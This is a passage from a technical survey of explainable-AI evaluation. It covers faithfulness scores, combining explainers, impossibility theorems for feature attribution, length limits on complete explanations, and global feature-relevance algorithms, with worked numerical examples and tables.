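The cut-off may cause some of the conflict. It should label about a quarter of explanations faithful, but for Llama 70B on ECQA, the share was at least 42% on the first score, because 42% were labelled faithful on that score and unfaithful on the second. Many explanations must have tied at the cut-off. In over 90% of the conflicts on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, the explanation was labelled faithful only on the first score. In most conflicts on questions about causes, it was labelled faithful only on the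 second. A different cut-off could change these figures considerably.

Both scores also have the more basic problem that a model following whatever text it is given will pass a rewriting test, even if its original explanation was unrelated to its original answer.

Dhaini and colleagues put the explanations that each score rated most faithful into prompts as worked examples, and found that the choice of score affected accuracy. For Mistral 7B on GSM8K, accuracy was 6 percentage points lower than with randomly chosen explanations when they used the first score, and 41 points lower with the second. For Llama 70B, the explanations chosen by either score raised accuracy by at least 35 points. These effects do not show which score measures faithfulness better, because a false account of a model's reasoning can still be a helpful example. Dhaini and colleagues advise against treating any single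 score as the truth.

### Combining explainers to raise several scores

If explainers have different weaknesses, a combination might do better than any of them. Bhatt and colleagues proved that when two explainers are combined in a weighted average, the average sensitivity of the result is at most the same weighted average of their average sensitivities. But averaging can make explanations more complex. If one explainer gives two features the attributions −1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1, both explanations have a complexity of 0. Their average is −0.5 and 0.5, which has a complexity of ln 2, the maximum for two features.

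Bhatt and colleagues therefore propose procedures that search for a combination of the explanations that is no more complex than any of the originals. In this example, the result must have a complexity of 0, so it can credit only one feature. The explainers disagreed about which feature mattered, and the simpler combination hides that disagreement. To lower sensitivity, they also propose combining an input's Shapley values with those of its nearest neighbours. For the lender's model, this would blur the real change at age 25.

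Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, calculate the best weights for each prediction. Their method works for infidelity and for average sensitivity with squared distances, among other scores. For these scores, where low is good, they prove that

score of the combination = weighted average of the separate scores − a term that grows with the differences between the explanations

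The second term is never negative, so the infidelity of a combined explanation is never higher than the average infidelity of the explanations in it. For example, occlusion gave the features a, b and c attributions of 0, 0 and 0.2, and the Shapley values were 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. With two features removed at a time, occlusion had an infidelity of 0.21 and the Shapley values had 0.11. A simple average of the two explanations has an infidelity of 0.08. The best weights, one third for occlusion and two thirds for Shapley values, give attributions of about 0.27, 0.27 and 0.20, with an infidelity of 0.07.

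It is doubtful whether this mixture is a better explanation. Occlusion measures how much the score falls without each feature, and the Shapley values add up to the model's full score of 1.0, but the mixture does neither. The best weights for the mixture also depend on the test, since occlusion alone has an infidelity of zero when the test removes one feature at a time.

Decker and colleagues tested their method on several image classifiers. The table shows average sensitivity for two of them (low is better).

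| Explanation | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Simple average of all explainers | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Weights chosen for faithfulness | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Weights chosen for both | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Weights chosen for stability | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Choosing weights for both goals achieved most of the possible gain in stability. But the most stable single explainer was guided backpropagation, whose heatmaps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the entire network. Plain gradients, which passed that check, were the least stable. Stability and dependence on the model can therefore conflict, and optimizing only stability can favour an explainer that depends little on the model. An explainer that always gave the same attributions would then get all the weight.

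Optimizing a faithfulness score is safer because that score at least depends on the model's outputs. The theorem still guarantees only a better score, which doesn't necessarily mean a better explanation. A stronger test would choose the weights using one score, then evaluate the result with a simulatability test or a second score that removes features differently.

### What each family of scores can and cannot detect

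| Scores | What they take in | What they test | What can fool them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity of a rule set | The outputs of the rules and the model on the same inputs | Whether the rules reproduce the outputs | Data in which almost every output is the same |
| Coverage, validity and sharpness (ExSum) | A rule and the attributions for many inputs | Whether a general claim about the attributions holds | An explainer that ignores the model |
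| Faithfulness by changing the input | An explanation and the model's outputs on changed inputs | Whether the outputs respond as the explanation implies | Unnatural inputs, or an explainer that removes features the same way as the test |
| Randomization checks | Explanations before and after randomizing the model | Whether the explanation depends on the model | An explainer that produces random noise |
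| Simulatability | Explanations, the model's outputs and a simulator's predictions | Whether explanations help someone predict the model | Leaked answers, or explanations that only teach the subject |
| Stability | Explanations of similar inputs | Whether small changes leave the explanation similar | An explainer that never changes its answer |
| Simplicity | A single explanation | Whether a few features have most of the attribution | An explainer that picks one feature at random |
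| Plausibility | An explanation and human annotations | Whether the explanation matches human judgement | An explainer that imitates people and hides a model's flaws |

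## What explanations can reveal about a whole model in principle

A mathematical proof can sometimes show whether any explanation of a given class could avoid the problems found in existing explainers, which experiments with those explainers cannot show. Two theorems set limits, one on attributions and the other on explanations that leave nothing out. A third, more encouraging result is that finding the features that determine a model's labels overall can be easier than finding those that determine a single label.

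### One attribution, opposite behaviours

The two models in the earlier example had identical importance charts, but a reader could still tell them apart by their explanations of single inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that single-input explanations can also fail to distinguish models, because models that behave in opposite ways near an input can have exactly the same attribution for it.

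The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions sum to the output minus the base value (here, the average output over a set of baseline inputs). It is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP has both properties in its usual version, which fills in missing features independently of the ones it keeps. Integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the input being explained, also has both.

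Some baseline inputs must also lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and the class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in any chosen way inside the neighbourhood and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are rich enough, but linear models are not, and attributions describe their behaviour correctly.

Suppose a lender's model scores applicants by income alone, and the baseline is two people who earn €30,000 and €80,000. The table shows two models the lender might have.

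| Income | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|
| €25,000 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| €30,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| €35,000 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| €80,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

By completeness, the income attribution for the person earning €30,000 is their score of 0.50 minus the average baseline score of 0.60, or −0.10, under both models. Yet earning slightly more would help this person under model A and hurt them under model B. If both models instead gave a score of 0.30 at €80,000, both attributions would become +0.10, although neither model would have changed near €30,000.

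The general proof changes the model in the same way, far from the input, until the attribution equals any chosen value. The argument extends to models with many features by linearity, because the proof can use a model in which the other features have no effect.

Now suppose a reader has to decide from the attribution alone whether the model is A or B. The reader sees −0.10 in both cases, so the probability p of answering "B" is the same for both. The answer is right with probability 1 − p if the model is A, and with probability p if it is B. In general,

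specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here specificity is the reader's lowest chance of being right across all models that behave like A near the input, and sensitivity is the lowest chance across all models that behave like B. A reader who ignored the attribution and tossed a coin would score 50% on both, which reaches this limit.

The theorem holds for any two behaviours, including "the feature matters" and "the feature has no effect", so attributions of zero can also mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival results.

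The limit in *The Attribution Impossibility* arises when features carry the same information. The limit here has a different source, since the lender's model has only one feature.

### How much the limit matters in practice

Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, so one problematic pair of models is enough to prove the theorem. Such models might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied how often attributions mislead on average.

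For very simple models, such as ax² − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 provably disagrees with the direction in which the model's output is moving for at least a quarter of the models. For ax² − x, the disagreement rate is between 28.6% and 30.9% if the baseline is centred on zero and the average of its square is between ½ and 1. Always answering "falling" would be wrong for 30.9% of these models, so the attribution adds almost nothing to that guess.

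They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 inputs per network, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They tested whether attributions could be used to predict whether raising the feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

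Gradients have an advantage in such tests because they measure the slope at the input itself, without a distant baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a gradient always reveals whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. But a correct gradient can still be uninformative. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines an explanation as informative only if it narrows down how the model can behave, beyond what the prediction already reveals. Gradients of piecewise constant models, such as decision trees, do not meet this definition because they are zero at almost every input.

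The theorem also concerns only one explanation at a time, so it does not rule out learning about a model from many explanations, as ExSum does. A reader who saw explanations for incomes of €25,000 and €35,000 as well could tell the two models apart, because the attributions would be −0.15 and −0.05 under model A, but −0.05 and −0.15 under model B. Differences between attributions are harder to interpret, however, when features interact.

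### Asking the model directly

In the lender example, the extra attributions show only how the scores differ, which anyone could learn by running the model on those incomes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this more direct approach of stating the question precisely and then running the model on enough changed inputs to answer it.

They worked out how many runs this takes for the question of whether a feature affects the output at all. Their test tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ of the original and reports an effect if the output moves far enough. It never reports an effect that does not exist. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, the test detects an effect of size ε with probability

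1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect the effect 92% of the time. Testing ten features together, such as the pixels of a watermark, takes roughly 20,000 runs for a similar result, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Limiting how fast the output can change makes this test possible, but the impossibility theorem for attributions still holds for models with such a limit.

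### Why a complete explanation has to be long

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved a limit that applies to explanations in any form, including prose, rules and computer code. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. Their theorem implies that four things cannot all be true:

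- The task is complex.
- The model performs well.
- The explanation is completely faithful.
- The explanation is short enough for people to understand.

They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that turns an input into the correct output, which is known as conditional Kolmogorov complexity. They measure performance by the model's surprise, −log Q(Y | X), where Q(Y | X) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output Y for the input X. A perfect model has a surprise of zero. If ℓ is the length of the explanation for X in bits and C(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program, then on average

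−log Q(Y | X) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(Y | X) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on the model. In words, the surprise plus the length of the explanation must be at least the length of the shortest program, apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term. A global explanation has to account for the model's behaviour on every input, so it cannot be much shorter than the longest of these local ones.

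The proof uses the explanation to build a program that produces the correct output. A completely faithful explanation supplies the model's probabilities, and a standard coding method uses these to give each output a code about as long as its surprise. The program consists of the explanation, the code for the correct output and a fixed decoder, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program that produces this output.

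For example, suppose the correct response to some request is always the same list of a million random bits. A model that always gets it right has no surprise, but a completely faithful explanation needs about a million bits because it has to contain the list. If a new random list were correct each time, the best model would have a surprise of a million bits, but a completely faithful explanation could be as short as "all lists are equally likely". An explanation therefore has to be long when a model can learn the task but no short program can perform it, not merely when the correct responses are random.

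### What the length limit leaves open

An earlier paper, *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025), proved that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. Replacing a needlessly complicated model with a simpler one might avoid that problem, but it does not avoid the limit that Suzuki and Wang found, because C(Y | X) depends on the task, not the model.

The inequality is much weaker for classifiers than for models that write essays or draw pictures. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, since a program can just print it. C(Y | X) is therefore tiny for a one-word verdict on a film review, and even a very short explanation satisfies the inequality. To get a useful limit for a classifier, we would have to treat its verdicts on many inputs as a single long output.

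The constant c accounts for the length of the program that interprets the explanation, including any background knowledge the program contains. A well-informed reader may therefore need only a much shorter explanation than the other terms suggest.

Nobody can calculate the complexity of a real task, because no general procedure finds the shortest program. Suzuki and Wang argue that language is probably complex, since no system wrote well before large models existed. They also compare model size with human reading speed. The weights of a fairly small language model with 7 billion parameters take up 28 billion bits even after heavy compression, and someone who read day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take about seven years. But the weights are only one complete explanation, and their length does not show how long the shortest one is.

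The theorem applies only to explanations that are completely faithful to the model. It sets no minimum length for a rule set that matches the model on 99% of inputs, or for an accurate account of one part of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts that matter for an application, and that AI governance should assume explanations will always be incomplete, though the theorem doesn't show how much they must leave out.

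### Which features determine the label?

Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, study a very modest kind of global explanation: a small set of features that largely determines the model's label. They score a set K in two ways:

local relevance of K for x = the probability that a random input that agrees with x on K gets the same label as x

global relevance of K = the average local relevance of K over random inputs x

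Local relevance resembles the precision of an anchor. Global relevance is the probability that two random inputs that agree on K get the same label.

This example uses two models. The first is the "exactly one" model from the example of identical importance charts, where an output of 1 now counts as a positive label. The second is a "both" model, which gives a positive label only if a and b are both 1. As before, all four combinations of a and b are equally likely.

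| Features in K | Global relevance for "both" | Global relevance for "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| a | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

For "both", two random inputs are both positive with probability 1/16 and both negative with probability 9/16, so the relevance of the empty set is 10/16 = 0.625. If the inputs agree on a, their labels always match when a = 0, because both are negative, and match half the time when a = 1, because the labels then depend on b. The relevance of {a} is the average of these two cases, 0.75. For "exactly one", knowing a gives no information about the label, so the relevance stays at 0.5 until K contains both features.

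A greedy method would therefore stop on "exactly one" before selecting any features. The guarantee for greedy selection in submodular pick does not apply here, because when features are independent, a feature adds at least as much relevance to a set as to any subset of it.

Features with high relevance are not always useful for prediction. For "both", someone who always guesses "negative" is right 75% of the time. Knowing a raises the relevance from 0.625 to 0.75 but does not improve that accuracy. Relevance scores also need to be compared with the empty set's score, which would be 0.905 for a model that labels 95% of inputs negative.

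### Finding the best set of features

Koriche and Bounia avoid the problem with greedy selection by rewriting the model as a sum of terms, each involving a particular set of features. If −1 and +1 replace 0 and 1 for the features, and also stand for negative and positive labels, the two models become

both = −½ + ½a + ½b + ½ab

exactly one = −ab

They proved that the global relevance of K is

½ × (1 + the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that use only features in K)

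For "both", every squared coefficient is ¼. The empty set includes only the constant term, so its relevance is ½ × (1 + ¼) = 0.625. Adding feature *a* brings in a second term and raises the relevance to 0.75. For "exactly one", the only term involves both features, so neither helps by itself.

Their algorithm can find such terms without seeing inside the model:

1. It runs the model on pairs of inputs that share some feature values, and uses the results to estimate the total squared coefficient of a whole group of terms. It discards groups with a small total and splits the others until it has found the large individual terms.
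2. It drops features that contribute little to the terms it has found.
3. It tries every set of at most k remaining features and returns the one with the highest estimated relevance.

With high probability, the result is within ε of the best possible relevance. If k, ε and the number of values per feature are fixed, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of features.

### Why the global problem can be easier

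The corresponding local problem is NP-hard even for decision trees, in part because local relevance can fall when K grows. For example, the "both" model gives the input a = 1, b = 0 a negative label. A random input gets the same label 75% of the time, but a random input with a = 1 gets it only 50% of the time, so adding a to K lowers the local relevance for this input. Averaged over all inputs, the gains at least offset the losses, so global relevance never falls. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) proves that global scores of this kind have such regularities, which local scores lack. These regularities make it possible to efficiently compute global explanations with guarantees, even for neural networks.

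Averaging also reduces the importance of rare exceptions. The squared coefficients of a model add up to 1, so at most 100 terms can have a squared coefficient of 0.01 or more, however many features there are. An algorithm can ignore the small terms with little effect on the average. But the input that a local explanation has to explain may be one of the rare exceptions.

A local question can also have far more correct answers than a global one. Suppose a model outputs "yes" if at least 10 of 20 features are present. For an input with all 20, any ten of them guarantee that output, which gives 184,756 equally short explanations. Only the full set of 20 determines the output for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) proves that if two sets of features each determine the output for every input, the features they share do too, which means there is only one smallest global set.

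The comparison with local explanations is imperfect because many of the hardness results concern exact scores or the smallest possible set, while Koriche and Bounia's algorithm allows an error of ε.

### How the algorithm performed

Koriche and Bounia first tried an artificial model in which one feature was helpful alone and the others only in combination. Their algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. The greedy method got stuck on the feature that was helpful alone in 28 of the 30 runs where the right set had at least three features.

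On neural networks trained on nine real datasets, the difference was much smaller. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. The relevance of the greedy method's set was never more than 0.018 below the best. The greedy method took a fraction of a second, while the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes for sets of five features on the datasets with published times.

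These datasets had at most 20 features, which allow only 15,504 sets of five, so the researchers could find the best set by checking them all. The algorithm should be most useful with many more features, but with about 60, it took several hours and its second step eliminated every feature. The guarantee was then uninformative, because the permitted error of 0.35 exceeded the improvement any set could offer.

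The method also assumes that features are independent. For a model that predicts reoffending, the best three features were whether a person was over 31, whether they were under 25 and whether they had more than two prior offences. This set had a relevance of 0.86, but the calculation included imaginary people who were both over 31 and under 25. The result identifies age and prior offences as the main influences on the model, but it does not show which combinations lead the model to predict reoffending. To find those, someone would still have to run the model on each combination or write a rule and test it.
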